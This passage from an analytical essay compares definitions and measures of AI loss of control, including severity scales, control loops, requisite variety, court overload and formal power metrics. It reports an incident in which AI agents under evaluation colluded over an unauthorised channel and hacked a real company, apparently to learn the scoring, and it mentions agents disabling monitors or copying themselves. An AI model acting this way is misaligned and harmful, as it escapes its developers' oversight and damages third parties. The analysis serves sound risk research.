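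None of the 12 scenarios scored low enough to be a Deviation, so Stix and colleagues concluded that the term "loss of control" shouldn't cover Deviations. This gives officials a way to avoid false alarms. But the filter may have produced part of this result, since it excluded 28 of the 40 scenarios because the team couldn't estimate their cost. Writers are also unlikely to publish a detailed scenario about a minor mishap.

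The team also used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph. They acknowledge that the two can differ, but think the values are close enough for these 12 cases. The graph therefore can't show a harm that is mild in any one year but very hard to stop, which is what a gradual loss of influence would look like.

Stix and colleagues reasonably left human disempowerment out of a report that tries to avoid speculation, but that doesn't settle how their scheme would classify a future in which humanity survives without power. Suppose people in a hundred years are healthy and rich but can no longer change any important decision, and never will. The scheme's upper boundary is an existential catastrophe, which the team describes as humanity losing control over its future in an absolute sense. By that description, this future is Strict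 loss of control. If people could still regain their influence through enormous effort or sacrifice, it would be Bounded.

If output kept growing throughout, there might be no economic loss to enter in the dollar scale's formula, which has no value for a loss of zero and gives a score of 0 for a loss of $1. The scale would therefore put this future in the lowest category, even though it fits the definition of the highest. Stix and colleagues suggest that later researchers could measure severity by health or wellbeing instead of money. That might improve the scores for pandemics, but it wouldn't help here, because these people are healthy and may be content.

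### Active and passive loss of control

The safety report deals with the same difficulty by dividing loss of control into active and passive forms. In the active form, an AI system defeats people's efforts to manage it, for example by disabling a monitor or copying itself to another server. In the passive form, people gradually lose control by relying too much on AI. Uuk and colleagues, who summarise an earlier edition, add that competition and trust in the systems can lead people to hand over important decisions, which may then become too complex or opaque for anyone to step in.

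A hypothetical bank starts using AI to approve loans, with a clerk checking each one. Ten years later, the system has never disobeyed or hidden anything, but the bank makes a thousand times as many decisions, the clerks who understood them have retired, and nobody can explain why a particular customer was refused.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to the active form, for which it lists three conditions: the AI system must be able to undermine control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The bank's system meets neither of the first two. It only has to be good enough for people to stop checking. Even improved tests for deception or self-replication would therefore miss the passive form.

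Other definitions differ on whether to include passive or gradual loss of control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes "passively ceding control". Uuk and colleagues exclude this and define loss of control as the developer's inability to predict or steer the system reliably. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the safety report's 2026 definition but includes gradual disempowerment as a type of "accidental" loss of control. He contrasts this with "adversarial" loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against people.

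Gruetzemacher intends his distinction to guide the response. He recommends measures that escalate step by step against an adversary, and circuit-breakers, which are automatic interruptions like the trading halts on stock exchanges, for accidents. He reasons that an accident should stop once something breaks the connections that sustain it. This makes sense for trading programs that drive each other into a crash. It is much less convincing for gradual disempowerment, which he describes as including a society that has lost its survival skills or can't collectively decide to shut its AI off. A stock exchange can reopen the next morning because the traders are still there. If people had forgotten how to run the water supply, suddenly interrupting the AI would leave them without water. They would also have to agree to install the circuit-breaker first, which a society unable to make collective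 decisions about its AI may not manage.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, studied how outsiders could detect a loss of control, and interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety. One of their two threat models is an agent that escapes and gathers resources. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent optimises beyond what the institution intended, which AI already has the capabilities to do. They found that operators of useful agents review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually give up authority they never meant to transfer. They argue that to detect this, monitors must watch how people responded to the agent rather than what the agent did.

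### Control as commands and feedback

An older method from safety engineering can describe both forms in the same terms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) and its method of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an approach engineers have used for decades in safety-critical industries. In this approach, safety means keeping a system within set limits, and an accident happens when the arrangements for keeping it there fail.

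In a basic control loop, a controller, here a person or team, sends commands to a process that includes an AI system. An actuator carries out the commands, for example by updating the system's instructions or shutting it down. A sensor reports what the process is doing. The controller chooses the next command using a mental picture of how the process works, which engineers call a process model. A command can go wrong in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when needed, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.

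Barrett and colleagues apply this to an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent scans chat messages and flags possible bomb threats. Suppose the agent begins to miss threats because people have started using new slang. The agent is doing what its developers trained it to do and the off switch works, but the staff see fewer alerts and conclude that the danger has passed. They have lost control of the task because their process model is out of date, though a definition based on disobedience would not count this as loss of control.

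The method also covers cases in which people can give a command but won't. Barrett and colleagues list dependency among the causes of failure. Managers may keep a system running even when they recognise that they should take it offline, because the company earns its revenue from it, because an essential service would stop, or because they have staked their reputations on it. Control loops can also decay before anything goes wrong. Drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson, Barrett and colleagues explain that organisations become complacent after years without accidents, and that their understanding of the process becomes outdated. Several weaknesses can build up until one event exposes them all, though regular audits can find them earlier.

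Someone still has to decide which losses matter. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the companies that build advanced AI, and defines losses as outcomes that developers and executives would regard as unacceptable. These include lost revenue, damaged reputation, leaked intellectual property and a loss of human control over internal infrastructure or code. The company's customers, or the people whose jobs it automates, would list quite different losses, which would lead to a different analysis.

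### The July 2026 break-in

Whether an incident in July 2026 counts as loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. The agents should have been isolated, but many exchanged messages over an unauthorised channel and joined in the attack. METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. About a week after the attack began, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

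The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would count this incident as a loss of control, unless its condition about harm to humanity applies to every item. The evaluation tested hacking, but the agents went beyond its intended scope when they attacked a real company. Uuk and colleagues' definition would also count the incident, because the developer failed to predict or steer the agents.

The break-in fits the EU code's literal definition of loss of control, because it showed that people couldn't reliably direct the agents. Stix and colleagues use a narrower definition based on the amount of damage, and would class the break-in as only a Deviation unless it cost more than about $1.4 billion. The five-day reporting rule avoids this dispute because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not they count as loss of control.

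The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would probably not count this incident as loss of control. The agents operated outside anyone's control for a time, but OpenAI regained control, and the report's definition requires that doing so be extremely costly or impossible. The Singapore Consensus would exclude the incident for a similar reason. SB 53's entry on loss of control would apply only if someone had died or been injured.

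People who accept the same account of the break-in could still disagree about whether control was lost, because under some definitions control is lost when a system stops following its instructions, and under others when nobody can bring it back. A newspaper counting loss-of-control incidents in 2026 could honestly report one or none for this case.

OpenAI could act against the agents once it knew about them, so the more serious gap in the loop of commands and feedback seems to have been in the feedback. For about a week the company didn't know there was anything to stop. A test that only checked whether agents obey a shutdown command could have given a perfect result the day before.

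The incident also made part of the safety report out of date. In February the report said that behaviour that undermines control had appeared in rudimentary forms in particular laboratory settings, and that the systems usually failed in basic ways or were caught. By July agents had left a test and broken into a real company, although this was still far from a system that nobody could bring back under control.

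### What the narrow view can show about gradual change

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as losing command of an AI system, and describes it as most likely to emerge gradually, with models exerting influence over social, economic and other decisions. It grades the danger on an ordinal scale, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. An organisation could use such a scale to record that its command of a system had weakened from one year to the next.

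Suppose a port uses AI to schedule its ships and cranes. Every year the harbour master switches the system off for a day as a drill. In the first year the staff run the port by hand at 90% of its usual capacity. Six years later they manage 40%, because most of the schedulers have left. In the tenth year the port cancels the drill, because a day without AI would leave the region short of food. The system has obeyed every command, but switching it off would now do more harm, and an auditor can measure the increase.

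By the tenth year the port meets one half of the safety report's 2026 definition, because regaining control would be extremely costly. It doesn't meet the other half, because the harbour master can still switch the system off, so it isn't operating outside anyone's control. But switching it off would have such bad consequences that the option is of little use. Barrett and colleagues would treat this as a failure of control if the system became dangerous and dependence on it kept the harbour master from acting. So the narrow view can record a gradual loss at the port, provided that its definition covers commands whose consequences are too severe for people to give them.

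This is much harder to extend from one port to a whole economy. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't yet deal with systems that have no single controller, and an economy is such a system. A thousand harbour masters may each be able to shut down their own port for a day, because ships can go elsewhere. But none of them can learn from a drill at their own port what would happen if all the ports stopped together, and none has the job of deciding whether the country should depend on AI so heavily.

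The narrow view also assumes that command belongs to whoever runs the system, so it would not count the loss to dockworkers who can no longer stop a port by striking because its owner has replaced them. The EU code lists concentration of power and risks to democratic processes as examples that companies should draw on when they look for systemic risks, but it doesn't include them in its definition of loss of control or among the four risks that every signatory has to assess.

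## Control as the ability to set and achieve goals

Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that are a foregone conclusion. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of states any of which would satisfy them. Dockworkers whose strikes no longer stop the port have lost control under this definition, because they have lost a way of getting something they wanted.

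Each condition rules something out. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Nobody can plausibly travel faster than light. People can win the lottery, but not reliably without cheating. The definition also covers choosing goals, so a man who gets everything he wants isn't in control if someone else decided what he should want.

A person can control some goals and not others. Chin and colleagues write this as a function f(g, s), which gives "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the means s can reliably achieve it. Suppose the dockworkers want higher pay and could once have won it by striking. After the owner automates the port, f(higher pay, strike) changes from yes to no. But if they could still win higher pay by voting for a higher minimum wage, f(higher pay, vote) is yes, and they still control that goal. An assessor therefore has to check which means people still have,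 as well as which they have lost.

### Who sets the goal and what achieves it

Chin and colleagues call whoever sets a goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve it a system. A delivery company is an entity, and its system includes trucks, drivers, routes and bonuses. Each driver is also an entity, with a smaller system of their own. A thermostat is only a system, because somebody else chooses the temperature. An entity can also be part of its own system. The American government set the goal of putting a man on the moon, and it was part of the system that did it, along with companies and up to 400,000 workers.

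An entity doesn't need to have a single mind or a membership list. For example, mathematicians as a field have the goal of discovering mathematical truths. Nobody set this goal, but an observer can infer it from what they do. Chin and colleagues treat simple AI tools as systems, but say an AI agent may count as an entity if it behaves in a goal-directed way, whether or not it is conscious.

This makes the definition flexible but harder to apply. Chin and colleagues describe humanity as having no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed way of steering itself. Somebody has to attribute goals to humanity before asking whether it achieves them, and Chin and colleagues admit that attributing goals can be subjective.

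### Four requirements

An entity needs four things to be in control, and some control is lost when any of them fails.

Control includes the ability to set goals and change them. A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can still have a holiday by changing the route, then the flight, then the destination, but will miss the flight and lose the holiday by insisting on the original route. A deadlocked parliament can't set goals at all. AI can make goals hard to change. Chin and colleagues imagine an organisation that pays a great deal for an AI system built around certain goals, later wants something else, and can't afford to replace the system.

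Control requires **a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting**, close to the loop that safety engineers use. The loop can fail at any step. Low sun may blind a truck driver, alcohol may cloud his decisions, or his brakes may fail. Chin and colleagues describe AI simulations that replaced opinion polls and reportedly gave less accurate results. A government that trusted them would be responding to a false picture of what voters wanted, even with the best intentions.

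**Requisite variety** means that the system must have enough different responses, and enough capacity to use them in time. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and dealt with routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven minutes for its staff. Klarna shrank its workforce, service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cuts had gone too far. The company had mistaken the assistant's speed on common questions for an ability to handle every kind of question.

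**Aligned sub-goals.** The parts of a system mustn't work against the whole, as a delivery driver does by stealing parcels. Between 2013 and 2019, software used in the Netherlands to flag "high-risk" benefit applicants discriminated against certain groups, and thousands of families were wrongly accused of fraud. Officials wanted to find fraud, but Chin and colleagues presume that the software was in effect selecting for features related to nationality and income.

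Improving alignment can reduce variety. For example, if a company dictates every turn its drivers take, the drivers will follow its instructions but won't be able to get around a closed road.

Chin and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate each kind of failure, so the cases can't show how often control fails or whether it is failing more often than before.

### Requisite variety in numbers

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist whose *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) dealt with control and feedback in machines and living things. Variety is the number of different states something can be in. In Ashby's setting, a disturbance occurs, a regulator responds, and the two together produce an outcome. The regulator's task is to keep that outcome steady.

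Suppose a regulator faces ten kinds of disturbance and has four possible responses, and that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. However well the regulator chooses, the ten disturbances will then lead to at least three different outcomes. If there were only two, each response could deal with at most two disturbances, so four responses could deal with at most eight. With five responses, the minimum is two outcomes. To keep the outcome always the same, the regulator needs at least ten responses, and for each disturbance one of them must produce that outcome.

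An online reference entry, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, gives the general formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances and R for the responses. V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so subtracting V(R) from V(D) is equivalent to dividing the ten disturbances by the four responses. In base 2, V(D) is about 3.32 and V(R) is 2, which leaves 1.32, or 2.5 outcomes, so in practice at least three. K stands for buffering, which absorbs disturbances before the regulator has to respond, as thick walls do for a heating system. If buffering merges the ten disturbances into five, K is 1, and four responses could limit the outcomes to two.

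Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that this is a limited tautology rather than a general law, and that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many cases that contradict it. The arithmetic follows if no response works equally well for two disturbances, but that assumption often fails. A roof, for example, is one response that keeps the floor dry in rain, hail and snow. So someone who counts ten problems and four remedies can't conclude that control has been lost without checking whether one remedy solves several problems. Dewhurst accepted that the idea could be useful in particular situations.

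Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. A boiler may be powerful enough for a blizzard and still leave the house cold because the owner has capped it to save fuel. They also consider speed and volume, since a missile defence that can stop any one missile may fail against a thousand at once.

### A court flooded with AI-generated filings

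American courts now receive more and stranger filings. Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. According to Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*, people without lawyers brought about 11% of these cases over the long term and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of docket entries (items on the court's record) in the first 180 days of their cases rose to 158% above the average before AI.

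The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that an AI-text detector flagged 18% of sampled complaints from early 2026, compared with one document in 800 from before 2023. The increase appeared in 44 of the 50 states at once, mainly in types of case that rely mostly on formulaic drafting, and there was none in patent law. Local causes don't explain this pattern well, though it doesn't prove that chatbots caused all of the increase.

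A court can run out of time even if it has a suitable response to every filing. Suppose a judge can read 30 filings a day and receives 25, a fifth of them from people without lawyers. If filings from people without lawyers increase by 158%, the judge receives about 33 a day and falls behind by about three. After a year of 250 working days, more than 700 filings are waiting.

The variety of filings also causes difficulty. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* quotes a Washington state judge who had to explain to a litigant that a document described the law accurately but had nothing to do with the case. She also said that people who used to file one or two motions can now file "10 motions in 20 minutes". According to Harrison Dupré's *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts*, a Florida couple who owed their homeowners' association a few hundred dollars filed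 up to twelve documents a day and accused the association and its lawyers of racketeering.

Suppose a court wants to decide every sound claim on its merits and dispose of every baseless one quickly. It can hold a hearing, dismiss the claim, impose a fine or refuse further filings. If it dismisses claims without reading them closely, it will dispose of baseless ones quickly but also wrongly dismiss sound ones that are badly written. The court no longer has the time it needs to tell them apart.

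Some responses can handle many filings at once. In Minnesota, after the court dismissed a man's handwritten complaint, he returned with a typed one and 50 additional filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz ordered that any more be shredded without notice. The order covers any number of filings, so Ashby's assumption doesn't hold for it and the court saves time. But a sound filing from the same man would be shredded too. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

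Whether these courts have lost control depends on the goal. Shah has warned that courts that can't manage the increase "will basically have to grind to a halt", according to Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*. But The Decoder reports that the length of cases and the pattern of results have hardly changed, so the courts still seem able to decide cases on time, though they are less able to read everything people send them.

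### Whose control, and at what level

The surge in filings also gave some people more control. In Vermont, filings by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all of the increase came from people asking the court to make the immigration service process their long-delayed applications for green cards or citizenship. Online guides advised them to draft the request with Microsoft's Copilot. Applicants who had waited for years gained a way to force an answer, but judges had less time for everyone else.

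Control can also be lost at one level and kept at another, as Chin and colleagues illustrate with the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had opened only four of the ship's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but kept control of the ship. It opened five, and they lost the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would still have lost their luggage and arrived late, but most would probably have survived. Most of them died, so they lost control of their highest goals as well.

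Levels also depend on whose point of view the assessor takes. Hiring a driver is routine for a delivery company, but getting the job may be one of the driver's main goals in life.

Several parties can also lose control together without any AI gaining it. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought for use in their own software. A fault at one of them could stop thousands of firms at once.

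Chin and colleagues treat an AI takeover as an extreme version of the same problem, in which AI creates more disturbances than any human system can handle. Their framework therefore covers both rogue AI and excess paperwork, but this makes loss of control a very broad concept. They also count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control, although voters exercise control when they vote a government out. Chin and colleagues reject the view that control over social systems is an illusion, but agree that nobody has complete control. So finding that somebody has lost control of something is weak evidence of gradual disempowerment. Stronger evidence would be a trend in which most people lose control of important goals.

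### Where two assessors could disagree

Chin and colleagues deliberately let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on who sets the goal. An engineer may require a machine to work 95% of the time, while a traveller may expect only to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

Suppose a court aims to decide its cases within a year and does so for 88% of them. An assessor who expects 95% says the court lacks control of this goal, while another who expects 80% says it has control. If the figure falls to 82% the next year, both assessors give the same answers as before, and neither records the decline. Assessors can fix this fairly easily by agreeing on a threshold in advance and publishing the percentage along with the verdict.

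"Plausible" causes more trouble because it determines which goals count. A trip to the moon was implausible for most of history but had become plausible by the middle of the twentieth century. Goals can also become implausible. If an assessor decides that automation has made it implausible for dockworkers to keep their jobs, losing those jobs no longer counts as failing to achieve a goal. The less influence people have, the fewer goals are plausible for them, so an assessor who considers only plausible goals may find that people achieve their goals very well even after losing much of their influence.

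### Goals that shrink

A hypothetical tenants' association sets ten goals in its first year. Four are small, such as getting the hallway lights fixed, and six are large, such as limiting rent increases and stopping a demolition. It achieves all four small goals and two of the large ones, a success rate of 60%. By the tenth year, the landlord's software sets the rents and answers the letters, and the association has stopped trying to influence rents or demolitions. It sets only the four small goals and achieves them all. Its success rate has risen to 100%, although it has far less influence.

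A reply can draw on Chin and colleagues, who arrange goals in a hierarchy, with day-to-day operational goals at the bottom, then tactical and strategic ones, and ideals at the top. Lower goals serve higher ones. People keep control when they replace a failed goal with another that serves the same higher goal, as the tourist does by taking a later flight. If the new goals no longer serve the higher one, people have lost control of the higher goal even if they achieve every new one. Giving up at the first failure also counts as losing control. So does what they call goal shift, where people's aims slowly change for the worse, as when researchers who wanted to publish good work come to want as many publications as possible.

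On this view, the tenants' perfect score is weak evidence of control. If they still want secure homes on terms they help set, working lights do very little to achieve that, and they have lost control of the goal that mattered.

The reply works only if the tenants still hold the higher goal. If they have come to believe that rents are none of their business, their small goals fit their ideals. Chin and colleagues can't simply call this a loss of control, because they accept that people may change even quite high-level goals, as in their example of a job applicant who decides to retire early. They also hold that control doesn't depend on how good a goal is.

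Suppose two people retire early after failing to find work. One then gets a good offer and turns it down. The other would have taken any job, never gets an offer, and after a few years says that retirement suits him. Both now have the goal of being retired and achieve it, but only the first could have achieved the goal they gave up, which was to work. An assessor can see this difference only by examining options that people don't use. Researchers who try to express power as a number count the goals people could reach, whether or not they pursue them.

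AI can also influence what people want. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which Gauthier and colleagues switched on the algorithmic feed for some of them. Those users' political attitudes became more conservative and stayed that way after they went back to a chronological feed. A change of political opinion isn't a lowering of goals, so this is only indirect evidence. But it shows that software can change people's views without their choosing it, and an assessor who relies on their current goals wouldn't notice.

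### What an audit would record

An auditor could start by choosing whose control to measure and at what level, then listing the goals those people hold in the first year. The auditor should keep the full list even if people stop pursuing some of the goals. Measured against its original ten goals, the association's record falls from six achieved to four.

The auditor would then check the four requirements every year:

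| Requirement | What the auditor records | Possible sign of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Which goals the tenants have dropped, and whether they stopped wanting them or stopped believing they could achieve them | Most of the dropped goals are ones they still want |
| Sensing, deciding and acting | Whether tenants hear about decisions in time, can agree on a response and get a result | They learn of a rent increase when the bill arrives |
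| Requisite variety | What the landlord can do, which answers the tenants have, and how many disputes they can handle each month | The software sends 300 notices a month and volunteers can contest 20 |
| Aligned sub-goals | Whether the tenants' lawyers, officers and AI assistants work towards the tenants' aims | An assistant recommends whatever closes the dispute fastest |

The auditor would need a survey to learn about dropped goals, and people don't always know why they have stopped wanting something. The auditor could check some answers by offering people a real chance to pursue a dropped goal, such as a seat on the panel that reviews rents, and seeing whether anyone takes it.

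Averaging the results would be a mistake, because an entity must meet all four requirements. An association rated 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of ten averages 7, but the high ratings hardly help if the 1 means that it never hears about decisions in time. Reporting all four ratings and highlighting the lowest would be more honest.

Auditors may also classify the same failure differently. Chin and colleagues discuss the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The failure counts as insufficient variety if the problem was that the seal couldn't cope with the cold, but as misalignment if the problem was that NASA's push for frequent launches conflicted with its goal of launching safely. Two auditors could agree on every fact about the tenants and still report different numbers of alignment failures, so they would need shared rules for classifying failures.

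If the auditor keeps the first year's list, the audit still shows a loss when people lower their goals, but it misses new goals that AI makes possible. For example, the tenants might use a chatbot to challenge unlawful fees that they could not afford to fight before. The auditor should add such goals to the list, but comparing this gain with the loss of influence over rents again requires a judgement about which matters more.

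## Control as the number of goals people can reach

If an auditor keeps using the tenants' original list of ten goals, the score still depends on what the tenants happened to want in the first year. Some researchers avoid this by counting everything a person could bring about, so that nobody's score rises when they give up on something difficult. Three measures of this kind come from research on animals, robots and AI systems, and none was designed to measure a society.

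### Empowerment

Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as high rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed measuring such options directly.

Counting the available actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. So they borrowed a quantity from communication engineering. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information it can carry, in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as the line. A person sends a signal by acting and receives it by sensing what happens later. Empowerment is the capacity of this line, or the most that the person's later sensations could reveal about their actions:

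empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions, S is what the person senses afterwards, and I(A; S) is the number of bits of information S carries about A. That number depends on how often the person picks each sequence, and the formula takes the highest value that any set of frequencies gives.

Suppose a woman stands in a large field marked out in squares. In one step she can stay where she is or move to one of the four neighbouring squares. She can reach five squares and tell them apart, so her empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Over two steps she can reach 13 squares, which gives 3.7 bits. In the corner of a walled yard she can reach only three squares in one step, which gives 1.6 bits. In a locked cell the size of one square, her empowerment is zero.

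Unreliable actions count for less. If each of two buttons lights its own lamp nine times in ten and the other lamp the rest of the time, the buttons give 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if they always worked.

Influence adds to a person's empowerment only if the person can sense it. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any result, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron firing. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the idea, describes empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". So a voter whose ballot changes a law she never hears about gains no empowerment from the vote. The influence doesn't have to be useful, however. An animal that lives in the dark and can produce a flash it can see has more empowerment than one that can't, even if the flash does nothing for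 it.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals. They wanted to know whether highly intelligent machines would tend to seek power whatever their objectives were, and they needed a definition of power to prove anything about it. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A reward function gives each state a number for how desirable it is, and each reward function stands for one possible goal. The POWER of a state is how well an agent starting there would do on average over many reward functions, if it acted as well as possible for each one:

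POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the starting state and R is a reward function. V is the largest total reward the agent can collect, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over being there. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

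Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states the average is 3/4, and with ten it is 10/11. Each extra option adds less than the one before, and the average never reaches 1.

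The score depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one gives 1 to the dead end and 0 to everything else, the dead end has the highest POWER. To deal with this, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions give one state more POWER than another. If the first state's options include a copy of the second's, the first has more POWER in at least as many versions as the second does. So more options mean more POWER for most goals, though not for all. They also point out that some of the shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice.

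POWER depends on whether an agent can go back. If the agent can move in either direction between two states in one step, their scores differ by at most 0.01 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. POWER would therefore barely fall after a loss that people could undo in the next step, but would fall noticeably if they entered a state they couldn't leave. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' fear of an irreversible loss, but an assessor has to know which losses people can still reverse.

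Turner and colleagues prove their results for a single agent and write that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking machines would disempower others. A rise in an AI system's POWER is therefore not evidence that people have lost POWER.

### Human power, step by step

In 2025, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, published a measure of people's control. It counts the goals a person could reach, gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably, and allows for human mistakes. Their 2026 revision derives most of the formula from axioms.

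*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. The assessor needs a list of goals that people might have, but doesn't need to know which ones anybody actually has.

The calculation starts with C, a person's chance of reaching each goal. To estimate it, the assessor supposes that the person has adopted the goal, predicts what they would do, and works out how likely they are to succeed given how everyone else, including any AI, is likely to act. Delay reduces C. If each step of waiting multiplies C by 0.9, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has a C of about 0.73. The examples that follow leave out delay.

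A person's individual power, I, combines these chances:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

The measure squares a person's chance of reaching each goal, adds the squares, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total. Someone who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the chance of reaching each goal is 50%, each contributes 1/4, the total is 2, and the person has 1 bit. Without squaring, the person would have 2 bits, the same as someone who can reach any of four goals with certainty. The result is negative if eight outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, because each contributes 1/64, the total is 1/8, and the person has −3 bits.

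The aggregate power of a group, P, combines the individual results:

P = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

Two people with 3 bits each contribute 1/8 apiece, for a total of 1/4, so P is 2. If one person has 5 bits and the other has 1, they contribute 1/32 and 1/2, and P is about 0.91. The average is 3 bits in both cases, but the unequal pair has less than half the aggregate power. Even if the stronger person gained unlimited power, P would rise only to 1.

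A powerful minister's gain therefore doesn't make up for an equal loss by a weaker wage earner. If the minister goes from 5 bits to 6 while the wage earner goes from 3 to 2, their total stays at 8 bits, but P falls from 2.68 to 1.91.

Heitzig and Potham then combine P over time and over possible futures. Their axioms allow three types of formula for each step, and they choose the type that penalises power that is uneven over time or uncertain. Later power counts for less, and the assessor sets how much less. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, a loss fifty years from now counts for about 8% of the same loss today. Most of a slow decline could therefore disappear from the total.

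### Which assumptions force the formula

The 2026 paper shows which assumption leads to which part of the formula. For individual and aggregate power, the main steps are these:

| Assumption | Form it forces |
|---|---|
| **Individual power** | |
| Only the chances matter, and not which goals they belong to. A better chance always means more power. Goals with equal chances in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher. Unreachable goals add nothing. | Transform each chance, add the results, and transform the total |
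| Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The first transformation curves upwards |
| Delaying everything equally never changes a ranking | Each chance C becomes C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unconnected areas of life adds up | The last transformation is a logarithm |
| **Aggregate power** | |
| Only individual power matters, and not whose it is. More power for anyone raises the aggregate. People with equal power in two situations don't affect the ranking. Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. | Transform each person's power, add the results, and transform the total |
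| Equal delay never changes a ranking, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the aggregate | Each person contributes −2^(−ξI), with ξ above 0 |
| With one person, power over unconnected areas of life adds up | The last transformation is minus a logarithm |

Taking the logarithm of the number of reachable goals lets independent choices be added. A man who can choose freely among eight jobs and, separately, among four towns has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, which is the sum of 3 bits for jobs and 2 bits for towns.

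Anyone who accepts these assumptions has to accept the formula, apart from a few constants, so we can ask a critic which assumption is wrong. The formula also ranks any two situations, including those a partial ordering can't rank, such as before and after people exchange a strike for a referendum. It does this by adding up people's chances of reaching the listed goals, provided that they accept the list.

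The assumptions don't fix ζ, the exponent on each probability, so it could also be 1.5 or 3. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice because it makes the scale symmetrical. With ζ = 2 and eight outcomes, the score runs from −3, when chance decides everything, to 3, when the person does. It is 0 when the same outcome happens whatever the person does.

They also don't fix ξ, which sets how much inequality matters. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, set it to 1, as the examples above do. If one person then loses their last choice, going from two options to one, no gain by a single other person who already has at least two options can make up for it, but gains by two others can if each goes from two options to more than four. The protection for each person is therefore weak in a large population. A thousand people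 going from eight options to sixteen would make up for 125 people losing their last choice.

The 2026 paper gives the general rule that a value of ξ protects a person's last choice against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with the same power. Protecting it against a million others would take a ξ of about 20, and the aggregate would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power. Both values satisfy the axioms, so choosing between them is a moral judgement.

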